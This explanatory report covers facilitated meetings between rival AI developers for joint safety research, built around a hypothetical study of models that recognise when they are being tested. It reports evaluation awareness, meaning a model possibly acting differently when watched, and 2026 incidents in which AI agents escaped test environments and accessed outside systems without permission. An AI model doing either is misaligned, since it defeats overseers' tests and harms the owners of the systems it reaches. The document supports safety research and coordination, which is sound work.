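# Facilitated Dialogue Between Competing AI Developers for Joint Safety Research

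## What a facilitated session between rival developers is

A facilitated session between rival AI developers is a private meeting at which a neutral person runs a discussion among researchers from competing companies. Its aim is joint safety research, in which two or more developers work on a shared question about making AI systems safe, for example by developing a common test or studying a failure. The companies are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They compete for customers, staff and investment, and each has private knowledge about its own systems and plans. Some of that knowledge concerns hazards they all face.

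The format comes mostly from diplomacy. In 1981 Joseph Montville, then at the US State Department, coined the term Track II for unofficial talks between influential people from opposed sides that supplement official negotiation. Track 1.5 talks also include officials acting in a private capacity. Among diplomatic formats, a session between developers most closely resembles the problem-solving workshop, a small, private, unofficial meeting in which members of rival groups analyse a shared problem with a facilitator's help. Much like a Track II participant, a company researcher at such a meeting is free to explore an idea but usually cannot commit the organisation to it. Unlike most Track II participants, the researcher also has a duty of secrecy to an employer and must consider competition law.

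### Three developers and a test that their models recognise

Suppose that three developers, A, B and C, each suspect that their newest model behaves differently when it recognises a test. This would be a serious problem because developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. All three have taken measurements but have not published them.

- Developer A looks inside the model. It trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations (the numbers that the network computes as it reads a prompt) and checks whether the probe can separate test prompts from real ones.
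- Developer B reads what the model writes, and counts how often it mentions that it may be under test.
- Developer C shows the model transcripts and asks it to sort the tests from the real conversations.

The developers are hypothetical, but the suspicion is well grounded. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used C's method to measure it in twelve models with 746 transcripts. They scored each model by AUROC, which here is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family scored highest. This is evidence that models can tell tests from real use, but Li and colleagues did not examine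 whether models act on the difference.

A, B and C would probably gain little from simply sending one another their figures, because their methods can give different results for the same model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, applied both A's method and B's to six open-weight models. At the best layer of every model, a probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no written sign that the model thought it was being tested, and prompt by prompt the two measures barely correlated (never above 0.19 in absolute value). A might therefore report a clear signal where B reports almost nothing. The paper notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already use different metrics to report on evaluation awareness. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment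 assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

Adopting C's method everywhere would not settle it either. Li and colleagues found that questions which work well on one model can do little better than chance on another, and that a fixed set of questions understated awareness by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst of their twelve models. Scores also depend on which model wrote the real conversations. This accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, enough to reorder a ranking.

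For released models, a meeting is largely unnecessary, because *EvalDetectBench* is public and anyone with access to a model can run it. But an outsider cannot run it on a model that is still in training, or see a closed model's activations or training history. Heidari and colleagues could follow evaluation awareness through training only in the Olmo models, whose developer publishes saved copies from successive stages. In those models, the distinction between test and real use was already present in the base model, grew sharper when the developer trained the model on example answers, and then held steady. A session could take up whether the models of A, B and C follow the same course. Only the three developers can find this out for their own models, and each would need the others' results to tell a quirk of its own training from something common to all three.

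### Who invites, who sees, who decides

Several neutral or semi-neutral parties might help A, B and C, and they are easy to confuse. A convener is the person or body that invites the parties, provides the setting and often pays for it. A facilitator is a neutral person who runs the discussion but has no power to decide its outcome. A mediator is a neutral person who helps the parties reach an agreement, often by carrying information between them, but has no power to impose one. The table compares the facilitator with four other roles.

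| Role | Who invites | Who sees confidential material | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | A convener, sometimes the facilitator's own organisation | Everyone in the room, but only what a participant chooses to bring | Each participant's organisation, afterwards |
| Mediator | The parties to a dispute or negotiation | The mediator, often in separate meetings, who passes on only what a party permits | The parties, by agreement |
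| Arbitrator | The parties, usually under a contract | The arbitrator and the opposing side | The arbitrator, whose ruling binds both |
| Auditor | The company under audit, or a regulator | The auditor, who sees one company's records | The auditor on the findings, the company or regulator on what to do about them |
| Trade association | Its own staff, on behalf of members | Staff and members, under the association's rules | The members, under those same rules |

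One role can turn into another during a session. If the person running it takes A's figures to B in a side room, they are mediating. If they check A's figures against A's own logs, they are auditing, and if they rule on whose measurement is correct, they are doing something close to arbitration. A, B and C might welcome any of these, but they should know beforehand which one they have agreed to, because it affects what each can safely disclose.

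In a recent case, the convener and the facilitator were separate parties. On 17 September 2026 King Charles III brought senior figures from AI companies to Dumfries House in Scotland. *The king and AI* (Chan, 2026) lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia among them. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then facilitated confidential discussions, as it explained in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), and published ten principles on 4 December. Its director told reporters that the gathering could not have happened without the king's "unique convening power" (Associated Press, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*). The talks produced no joint safety research, so the case illustrates the two roles but is little evidence of whether they would help A, B and C.

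JAMS, a dispute resolution provider, published *AI-on-AI Incidents* after OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems. The essay proposes joint technical sessions with neutral experts, so that both sides can trust one account of what happened without making proprietary details public. The two sides would then make enforceable commitments on testing and notification. Its author concedes that mediation cannot replace forensic investigation or reporting to regulators. The essay is an opinion from a firm that sells mediation, and it concerns a dispute, whereas A, B and C are not in one. Still, a joint technical session between them might look much the same to the participants as the kind the essay describes.

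The closest thing these developers have to a trade association is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) credits the forum with helping on high-level principles, joint policy messages and some information sharing, but expects direct work between developers to allow deeper technical exchange. A facilitated session is somewhere between the forum and direct work, since the developers talk directly but an outsider keeps the conversation on the problem.

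### The kinds of joint safety work, and which of them need a conversation

Proposals for joint safety research predate the current generation of models. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell et al., 2019) suggested common benchmarks, shared datasets and joint research on verifying what AI systems can do. Felstead's more recent list includes some of the same ideas and adds others. Five kinds of work recur, and they differ in how much they depend on people talking to each other.

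- Sharing incidents. A developer that understands its own failure can publish a report, and the others can read it. Conversation helps when the failure remains unexplained, or when it was a near miss that nobody would write up. Rivals also need to agree, once, on what counts as an incident.
- Exchanging methods. Publication does most of this job. A paper with working code lets another team repeat the measurement. What it usually omits is what the team tried without success, and that tends to come out only in answer to a question.
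- Common tests. These need conversation before anyone runs anything. A, B and C would have to settle what they are measuring, on which transcripts and with which questions, for the reasons that Li and colleagues give. Once they agree, they can run the test separately and publish.
- Pooled computing. Here one developer gives another, or a joint project, access to computing power for safety work. That takes negotiation and then a contract. Publication contributes very little.
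- Shared standards. Drafting needs conversation, since a standard that one developer writes alone is only that developer's practice. Adoption needs publication, so that outsiders can check who complies.

Felstead also lists jointly building models for safety tests and agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. An agreed pause is different because it limits what the companies make and sell.

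Conversations can also give developers information about each other's work that no paper contains. Askell and colleagues argue that joint work and personal dialogue make each developer's expectations about who is working on what more stable. If developer A learns that developer B has a team on evaluation awareness, A has less reason to think that its rivals are avoiding the effort it is making. This argument is theoretical but plausible.

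*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, identifies "areas of mutual interest" where developers risk little by collaborating. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete on aircraft but cooperate on aviation safety. The comparison only partly fits the running example. A rival could copy almost nothing from an AUROC score, but might learn a good deal from the stage of training at which the score rose and what the developer was doing at that stage. The same records can contain both safety information and commercial secrets, so a topic that looks low-risk on an agenda may become riskier once the discussion gets specific.

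### Why the question became pressing in 2026

During 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, reached outside systems without permission. The models that reached Hugging Face had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI. In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files linked to an old data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the public didn't learn of it until late September, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. By the end of September, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed that models had broken out of test environments, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to slow down and coordinate on safety standards. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed the call,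 and xAI's Elon Musk proposed that competitors test one another's models before release. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought developers already had enough reason to move at a safe pace. Rival developers had learned of each other's failures mainly through public disclosures, but on 29 September six companies signed a White House accord under which they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* calls this possibly the most important commitment in the document. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning their own standards body, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

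### What evidence exists

The evidence on whether such meetings work falls into four groups of unequal value.

Records of AI meetings show who attended, who ran the discussion and what text it produced. Examples are the Dumfries House announcement and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety. The proceedings name the facilitator, Alix Dunn of the firm Computer Says Maybe, and list staff of Meta, Nvidia and Cohere among the participants. Most of the others came from universities, non-profits and public bodies, so this was not mainly a meeting of rivals. Such records establish that facilitators work with AI companies, but they are weak evidence that facilitation changes what the companies do, since organisers or participants usually write them and nobody observes what the companies would have done otherwise.

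The method comes from political workshops. The participants in studies of those workshops had far stronger reasons to distrust one another than A, B and C have, but they had no products to protect. Montville also cautioned that there was no evidence that workshops would work for political leaders themselves. If that also applies to companies, which is uncertain, it is a reason to invite researchers rather than chief executives.

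Studies of rival firms are a closer match for AI developers' motives, because those firms also worry about trade secrets, customers and competition law. Their technologies differ from AI, though, and their shared findings may go out of date at a different speed.

Askell and colleagues describe a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem in which every developer would do better if all cooperated, but each believes it gains by defecting. A facilitated session might help by changing that belief, though the theory gives no estimate of how often it would.

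A search of preprints found no study that measures the effect of a facilitated research session between AI developers, though one may exist elsewhere. Such a study would be hard to do well because researchers would have to estimate what A, B and C would have learned without meeting, and there are too few frontier developers to form a good comparison group.

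## Who has brought rival AI developers together, and why they came

Several meetings have already brought rival AI developers together. Direct evidence about them comes mostly from the organisers' and participants' records, with press reports for the talks in Geneva. These sources describe the organisers' aims much better than the companies' reasons for coming, so explaining those reasons also requires some theory.

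| Meeting | Convener | Developers present | Confidentiality | Question | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop on confidence-building measures, 2023 | OpenAI and a research lab at Berkeley | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, going by the list of authors | Participants could stay anonymous | How to reduce the risks that AI models pose to international security | Published proceedings with a list of measures |
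| Geneva talks, July and October 2023 | The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation | OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere | Secret until the press reported them in January 2024 | The risks of AI, and how to encourage investment in safety research | Plans for further meetings |
| Singapore meeting, April 2025 | Singapore, with a planning committee of academics | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI | Names published, but each person spoke only for themselves | Which technical safety problems most need research | An agreed list of research priorities |
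| Ashby Workshops, February 2026 | Fathom, a US non-profit | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Chatham House Rule | Which of AI's challenges to society need the most collective action | A report by the convener, with recommendations |

### Four meetings between 2023 and 2026

A developer was one of the hosts of the 2023 workshop. OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, at the University of California, invited people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss confidence-building measures. The term became popular during the Cold War and covers steps that make rival states less likely to misread each other, such as a crisis hotline or an invitation to observe a military exercise. Participants heard presentations and then split into groups to design equivalents for AI models. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building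 Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list what they came up with:

- crisis hotlines
- incident sharing
- published descriptions of a model's limits and test results
- watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content
- joint red teaming, in which testers from several organisations probe a model for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses
- table-top exercises
- shared datasets and evaluations.

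Much of this would suit A, B and C, the three hypothetical developers whose models seem to recognise tests. Shoker and colleagues suggest that some incident sharing could be as simple as an informal meeting, because staff at different companies already have professional ties. But the participants did not settle the harder questions of which model behaviours would count as an incident, why a company would report one, and how others could trust the report while the company protected its intellectual property and its users' privacy. The listed authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but nobody from Google or Meta. Some participants chose to remain anonymous, so the list is not a complete record of who attended.

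The Geneva talks were closer to ordinary diplomacy. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* describes two meetings at which scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian developer, talked with representatives of Tsinghua University and Chinese state institutions. The White House and British and Chinese officials knew of the meetings beforehand. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* identifies the Shaikh Group as the leader of the talks. The group specialises in the Middle East and North Africa. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, said the aim was to draw attention to the vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities of widely used AI models, according to The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024). One negotiator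 expected later meetings to discuss technical proposals for adapting AI systems to each society's legal and cultural standards.

These articles all retell one Financial Times report, which relied partly on unnamed people, so they amount to a single source. They also describe something slightly different from a meeting of rivals, since Western companies met with Chinese academics and state bodies. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu stayed away, and Google DeepMind was briefed but did not take part, as DailyAI reported.

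A meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025 drew a much wider group of companies, among more than 100 people from 11 countries. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) has eleven contributors from six developers: four from Google DeepMind, two each from OpenAI and Microsoft, and one each from Anthropic, Meta and xAI. A planning committee of eight academics had drafted the text from existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and revised it over several rounds of comments. The committee left AI policy out of scope and defined its terms only for the purposes of the document. Both choices probably made agreement easier, because people who disagree about regulation, or about what "alignment" means, could still accept a list of technical problems.

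Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026. This time the contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* included staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei as well as people from the Western developers. They produced a companion report on AI agents, which sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs, and describes how developers apply them. The main text calls for research on tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. The problem that A, B and C share is therefore already on a research agenda to which their real counterparts contributed.

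Fathom invited a broader group to its 2026 Ashby Workshops, held over three days at a resort in Virginia. Fathom's *The Paradoxes of Urgency* (2026) reports that more than 150 leaders from government, industry, academia, civil society and the arts attended. The event page, Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops*, lists speakers including OpenAI's head of national security policy, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and Anthropic's head of government affairs for North America. All three work on policy and are very unlikely to be able to explain technical details such as how a probe reads a model's activations.

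The workshops ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who attended. Fathom published the speakers' names, so in practice the rule protected remarks more than attendance. Fathom's report on the event, *The Ashby Workshops* (2026), describes a panel of national security experts from the three developers, who agreed that even the people who build these systems struggle to convey to policymakers and the public how fast the work is moving. In another session, participants designed an independent body that would rate AI products for children and have access to proprietary data. That session is closer to what A, B and C need, because it raises the question of what a company would let an outsider see.

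Universities have also brought developers together. At a summit in Geneva, an Oxford research group hosted two workshops on trustworthy and secure AI for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, three governments and several standards bodies, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter*.

### A meeting of scientists, for contrast

The International Dialogues on AI Safety gather mainly scientists from China and the West rather than company representatives. The well-known researchers Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first in October 2023. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) credits the research organisation FAR.AI with organising and facilitating it, in partnership with Russell's research centre and the Ditchley Foundation. The participants proposed a joint strategy for reducing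 the risks of AI. The Ditchley Foundation later facilitated the talks at Dumfries House.

A scientist at such a meeting has no product to protect, so they can probably speak more freely about danger than an employee of A. A group like this could design a common test for evaluation awareness and urge every developer to use it, but as an outsider it would depend on the developers to run the test on their unreleased models.

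Some people took part in both kinds of meeting. Bengio, Russell and Zhang sat on the planning committee for Singapore in 2025, and Yao was on the steering committee in 2026. The scientists' contacts may have helped bring the companies in, but the published records don't show that. Organisers were to some extent learning as they went. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) offered them best practices drawn partly from Track II diplomacy, but it came out at the end of October 2023, after the Geneva talks and the scientists' dialogue had begun.

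### When it pays to share

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* offers a way to think about why a company would come, and about what it would do once it got there. Its three authors, all then at OpenAI, describe two companies that each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the paper, cooperating means keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. The same reasoning works for a smaller choice. Suppose that A must decide whether to bring its unpublished measurements to a session with B, or to turn up with nothing new. There are four possible results, and A attaches a value to each:

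- *a*, if both bring their measurements
- *b*, if A brings its own and B does not
- *c*, if B brings its own and A does not
- *d*, if neither does.

Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will bring its measurements. A does better by sharing if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Askell and colleagues derive five conditions for cooperation from this. High trust means a high *p*. Shared upside means a high *a*, and low exposure means *b* is not too painful. Low advantage means *c* is low, so A gains little by taking without giving. Shared downside means *d* is low, because everyone suffers if nobody cooperates.

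As an invented example, let *a* be 4, *b* be −2, *c* be 3 and *d* be 0. A should then share only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If a confidentiality rule improves *b* from −2 to −0.5, the threshold falls to one-third, so a convener can get A to share without increasing A's trust in B. But if *c* rises from 3 to 5, because B's data would give A a commercial lead, A does better in a single meeting by withholding, however much it trusts B and with either value of *b*.

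A third developer makes the two-thirds threshold harder to reach if A regards anything less than full participation as a failure. If A thinks that B and C are each 80% likely to share, and that they decide independently, the chance that both share is 64%, just under the threshold.

More trust can even backfire. Suppose the choice is whether to do the tedious work of building a common test. A would rather build it alone than have no test, but would much rather that B built it. The more confident A is that B will do the work, the less reason A has to start. Game theorists call this an anti-coordination game, and Askell and colleagues note it as an exception. Here a convener would do better to divide up the work than to try to build more trust.

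### What a convener can change

The five conditions are not equally open to an outsider's influence.

- High trust. A convener can do a good deal here. A, B and C each have measurements but don't know whether the others do. A convener could ask each of them privately and then, with their permission, tell all three that everyone has something to bring. Askell and colleagues think that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for getting cooperation started. Repeated meetings should help as well, since a developer that holds back in March can expect the others to hold back in June. However, the paper also warns that very rapid progress could make the situation more like a single encounter. Trust can also unravel. If B brings partial figures for an innocent reason, A may see a betrayal and respond in kind.
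- Shared upside. The convener can choose a question whose answer needs everyone, such as whether evaluation awareness follows the same course through training in all three companies' models. But if the answer would not affect what any of them does next, a skilled convener cannot make it valuable.
- Low exposure. This is where a convener has most control, through the agenda and the rules about who may repeat what. Shoker and colleagues add that safety research and performance research are separate streams, so companies can coordinate on safety while keeping performance work to themselves. That works for A's summary scores, but less well for its training records. No rule can make B's researchers forget what they heard.
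- Low advantage. Most of this is out of the convener's hands. Askell and colleagues expect the gain from defecting to be greater when the leading companies are close together, and a convener cannot spread them out. The paper looks to market forces, regulation and liability to reduce the reward for cutting corners. What a convener can do is arrange the exchange so that nobody sees anything until all three have submitted their figures. That removes much of the prize for holding back, although a developer could still submit something worthless.
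- Shared downside. A convener can't make the consequences of a bad test any worse, but can remind A, B and C that all three base release decisions on such tests. The escapes from test environments in 2026 probably did more to make developers feel a common danger than any agenda could.

The model is crude. Askell and colleagues admit that real cooperation comes in degrees, that a company may defect without meaning to, and that rivals may not be able to tell whether a partner has kept an agreement. That last problem seems especially likely between A and B, because each would report on systems the other cannot inspect.

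Even so, the conditions of the four meetings suggest a fairly simple explanation of why companies came. They had little to lose by attending, and staying away would have left rivals to shape the text or meet the officials. According to the published records, none of the meetings required a developer to reveal unpublished measurements of its own models. The questions were about international security, research priorities or society at large, and people could stay anonymous or speak only for themselves. These conditions made it easier to attend, but they also limited what anyone could learn there about a rival's models. A company could decide to attend for these reasons without trusting any of the others. Attendance at these meetings is therefore weak evidence of whether the same companies would come to a session meant for showing one another their results.

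### Does the convener need to be neutral?

Neutrality sounds essential, and the case for a facilitated session partly depends on it. The four meetings only partly bear this out.

OpenAI co-hosted the 2023 workshop with a university lab, and Anthropic still took part. The lab's involvement may have reassured people. Anthropic is the only clear frontier rival among the named authors, since Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer at the time and Hugging Face mostly hosts other people's models. The example is therefore limited, but it shows that a developer will sometimes accept a competitor's invitation.

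The Shaikh Group had no AI models of its own, but neither Google DeepMind nor the large Chinese companies took part in its talks. Singapore's government drew the widest range of developers, although it wants people to "embrace AI with confidence", as Song and colleagues put it, which is a respectable aim but not a neutral one. If neutrality were the main attraction, Geneva should have drawn a wider range than Singapore. The comparison is weak evidence, however, because the meetings took place in different years and on different subjects, and some companies may not have been invited. Attending an open scientific conference is also a smaller commitment for a company than joining secret talks with Chinese state institutions.

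Developers can also meet without outsiders. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs disclosed in September 2026 that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks.

A convener's neutrality depends partly on its funding. Philanthropists fund Fathom, which accepts no donations from corporations, including frontier developers. That removes an obvious conflict of interest, but Fathom also has a policy to promote. Fathom says the 2025 Ashby Workshops helped to launch and advance the Independent Verification Organizations model, which several US states are now considering. The 2026 report recommends the same model as a way to build trust. Fathom may well be right about it, but these organizations would presumably check the companies attending the workshops, so the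 companies have reason to ask how Fathom's views affect the programme and the summary.

OpenAI's role as host is a more direct conflict of interest, regardless of who paid. The funders of the Shaikh Group's talks, the Berkeley lab's part in the workshop and the scientists' dialogues have yet to be established, and a developer should find out who they were before treating any of these conveners as independent. In Singapore, staff of a government agency helped coordinate the writing in both years. The 2026 steering committee also included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. His inclusion probably brought both useful expertise and some industry influence over the text.

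A neutral convener probably affects what developers disclose more than whether they attend. If developer A hosted the session on evaluation awareness, developer B would have to show figures from an unreleased model to a rival's staff, and A might then write the summary. B could reasonably attend but disclose nothing of interest. A convener like Fathom would remove the worry about the figures, but B might still want a say in the recommendations.

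A developer's absence can damage a dialogue more than a host's opinions can. No one from Google or Meta co-wrote the 2023 workshop's proceedings. The published speakers at the 2026 Ashby Workshops include no one from Meta or xAI, though other guests may have come from either. Suppose developers A and B agree to spend a month checking their tests while C, which did not attend, goes on training. C gains from their caution, and A and B know it. Askell and colleagues point out that cooperation is harder when companies view the risk differently, because the cautious ones expect the others to take advantage. A convener that attracts only cautious companies is therefore missing the participants it most needs.

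### Attendance, agreed text and joint research

Most of those who came could not commit their companies to anything. The 2023 proceedings state that their claims do not represent the views of the authors' organisations. Contributors in Singapore in 2025 took part in their individual capacities. At the Ashby Workshops the companies' speakers were senior policy staff, who can speak for a company in public but would not normally assign its researchers to a project. One participant in Geneva was more hopeful about the reach of such talks, and predicted to the Financial Times that if this group agreed, "it's much easier to get others on board".

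Participants have limited authority partly because the meetings are meant for frank discussion. A chief executive can commit a company, as six did in the White House accord of September 2026, but is unlikely to know at which layer a probe works best. A researcher who does know must then persuade a manager back at the company.

Treating attendance or a published text as if it were joint safety research overrates what these meetings achieved. Attendance is the best documented of the three, and it shows that a convener could get people to come. Fathom reports that nine in ten participants in 2025 would recommend the event to a peer, which is a reasonable measure of whether they enjoyed it and found it useful but does not measure what their companies did afterwards.

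Agreed text shows a little more, depending on how the organisers produced it. Fathom's report is the convener's own account, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind endorse the recommendations. The Singapore text went through several rounds of comments, and its organisers present it as a broad consensus. But it drew on research agendas that three of the developers had already published, so those developers' staff may not have had to change their minds about much.

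Even a mechanism that rivals have formally agreed on may go unused. Shoker and colleagues give the example of China's military, which refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Companies are not armies, but A, B and C could similarly agree to report test failures to one another and then each find a reason to wait when a failure happened.

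No joint study by two or more developers appears in the published records of the four meetings. The closest is the 2026 companion report from Singapore, to which developers contributed descriptions of how they manage AI agents. Pooling existing practices is useful, but it did not require anyone to run an experiment.

The 2023 workshop's list included joint red teaming and shared evaluations. In 2025, two of the companies represented there, OpenAI and Anthropic, carried out a cross-evaluation, in which each tested the other's models. The workshop may have contributed to this, but the companies organised the exercise themselves, and the workshop's proceedings cannot show what caused it. Meeting at the workshop may have made it easier for staff to contact each other later. They may equally have known each other already, since several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

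Joint research by A, B and C would leave much clearer traces: a written protocol for measuring evaluation awareness, results from at least two of the companies' own models, and a named person responsible for the work at each company. Participants' notes or emails could then show whether the plan came out of the session or was already under way.

These meetings may have left no such traces partly for practical reasons. Participants in the 2023 workshop observed that meetings of this kind had been sporadic and organised by volunteers. They also thought incident sharing would need funding and a reliable third party with enough staff to collect the reports and check their quality. A two-day meeting provides neither the funding nor the third party. Singapore and Fathom have each held a second event, so both can evidently find the money and staff to bring people back, but a common test would also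 need someone to do the work between meetings.

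## How a problem-solving session is run

The meetings in Geneva, Singapore and Virginia gave developers reasons to attend, but nobody there had to work through an unsolved technical problem with a rival. John Burton, an Australian diplomat turned academic, devised the problem-solving workshop in London in the 1960s for a harder version of that task, and the Harvard social psychologist Herbert Kelman developed it further. Both men used it on wars and ethnic conflicts, so the evidence on how it works comes from political disputes, and most of it was reported by people who ran such workshops or studied under those who did. There is much less advice written specifically for AI, and none of it reports a trial between developers.

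### Where the method came from

In December 1965 Burton brought representatives of Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore to London for a week to discuss Indonesia's low-level conflict with the new state of Malaysia. He sat with a panel of academics. According to Mitchell, a conflict researcher who has written a history of the workshops, they made up the procedure as they went along. They wanted the visitors to stop repeating official bargaining positions and start analysing the conflict together. In the autumn of 1966 Burton held another week-long workshop, for Greek and Turkish Cypriots. Kelman was on the panel, and later spent more than twenty years running workshops on the Middle East.

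Burton took much of his approach from social casework, in which the caseworker supports clients without condemning them and helps them find their own solutions. He also drew on the Tavistock Institute in London, which worked with firms whose staff were in conflict, and on discussion groups at Gulf Oil, in which workers, managers and executives tried to solve company problems. The method therefore draws on business as well as diplomacy, though the people in those groups shared an employer.

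The hypothetical developers A, B and C may not have the kind of problem Burton had in mind in *Conflict Resolution* (1997), which separates disputes from conflicts. Disputes usually concern material things that people can divide, and bargaining or arbitration can settle them. Conflicts involve things that nobody can divide, such as a group's identity, and Burton thought the parties had to analyse those with a facilitator's help. If A demanded payment for its data, that would be a dispute, and a negotiator would be more useful than a workshop. But if the developers just don't understand why their measurements disagree, they have neither a dispute nor a conflict.

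Väyrynen (1995) argues in *Sharing reality* that Burton relied too heavily on universal human needs and neglected culture, and that a workshop is best understood as an attempt to find a shared reality. This view fits A, B and C better than Burton's because they have no injured identities to repair, but they use the term "evaluation awareness" for three different measurements.

### The steps, and what the facilitator does at each

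In one of his books, Burton describes the process from sponsorship and entry, through preparatory rules and analysis, to options, policies and the participants' return home. Kelman's agenda follows a similar sequence and is easier to apply to A, B and C.

The first step is to choose the participants. Rouhana points out in *Interactive Conflict Resolution* that in Burton's original model, decision makers selected the participants and received whatever solution they reached. Kelman invited politically influential people to attend unofficially. A researcher sent by a developer's head of safety has someone waiting for the result, while one picked by the convener may speak more freely but has to find someone to listen afterwards. The facilitator should check that each person knows the subject and can reach a decision maker, and shouldn't favour people merely because they already agree with each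 other.

The facilitator then meets each side separately. Before the Cyprus workshop, Burton visited both the Greek Cypriot president and the Turkish Cypriot vice-president. With A, the facilitator would explain the procedure and ask what A hopes to learn and what it cannot discuss. They would not carry offers from A to B, because that would be mediation. Many workshops never get past this stage. Mitchell describes a planned meeting on the Horn of Africa that the Six-Day War of 1967 disrupted, and one on Kashmir that was called off at the last moment when India and Pakistan went to war in 1971. A product launch or a public accident in the week before the session could also disrupt or prevent a meeting of A, B and C.

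In *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, Kelman and Cohen write that the setting, agenda, rules and interventions all serve an analytical approach. Under the ground rules, participants talk to each other rather than to an audience, try to explain before they argue, and don't have to agree on anything by the end. The facilitator interrupts speeches and attempts at pressure but does not rule on who is right. Burton's principles barred both the facilitator and the parties from using coercion.

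Next, each side sets out its needs and fears. In *Conflict Resolution and Reconciliation*, Kelman lists identity, security, recognition, autonomy and justice among the needs behind ethnic conflicts. The developers' concerns would be plainer. A may need a test it can rely on before a release. B may fear that a published score will make its model look deceptive, and C may fear that the others will press it to delay a launch. The facilitator asks one team to restate another's concern until the team that raised it accepts the wording. The facilitator doesn't tell B that its fear is unreasonable, and holds back proposals because an early one gives everyone something to attack or defend.

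Participants wait until this point to look for solutions that meet the concerns on all sides. A, B and C might decide to publish a common method without any company's scores, which would give A its test and spare B the headline. The facilitator can point out that a proposal doesn't address C's worry about delay, but should not put forward a favourite solution. Väyrynen describes the facilitator's job as creating an atmosphere in which the parties themselves can come up with new solutions. Kelman expects people to be more committed to an agreement they worked out together than to one an outsider brokered or imposed, which is a practical reason for this restraint. Burton also has the parties work out what they would lose under each option, including carrying on alone.

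The participants then discuss the constraints inside their own companies. A good idea from the session may fail because a product manager wants the same computing time, or because nobody at C is responsible for joint work. The facilitator asks each team to explain its obstacles to the others and doesn't treat them as excuses. Guest and colleagues retell a case from the Track II practitioner Peter Jones, in which two groups each thought their own side's politics were messy and the other's were orderly, so each waited for the other to act. The deadlock broke when Jones pointed this out. A could easily make the same mistake by assuming that B's leadership can simply approve a proposal, even though A knows how many of its own people would have to agree.

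Finally, the participants plan steps to overcome those constraints, including ways to help each other. If C's managers are afraid of being the only company to run the test, A and B could each confirm in writing that they will run it too. The facilitator records who has offered what, but makes no promises on a company's behalf. Kaufman's *Toward Innovative Solutions* devotes the final phase of a workshop to preparing people to return to their own communities, where they will meet colleagues who did not share the experience.

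The method is less settled than this account suggests. Rouhana complains that published descriptions often leave out how active the facilitator was, which tools the facilitator used and even what participants were asked to do. Some workshops concentrate on participants' feelings, others on stereotypes and personal communication, and others on the political problem. Participants who expect political analysis may dislike a facilitator who turns to either of the first two, and researchers who came to discuss probes would probably dislike it more. A convener who hires someone to run "a problem-solving workshop" should therefore ask to see an hour-by-hour plan.

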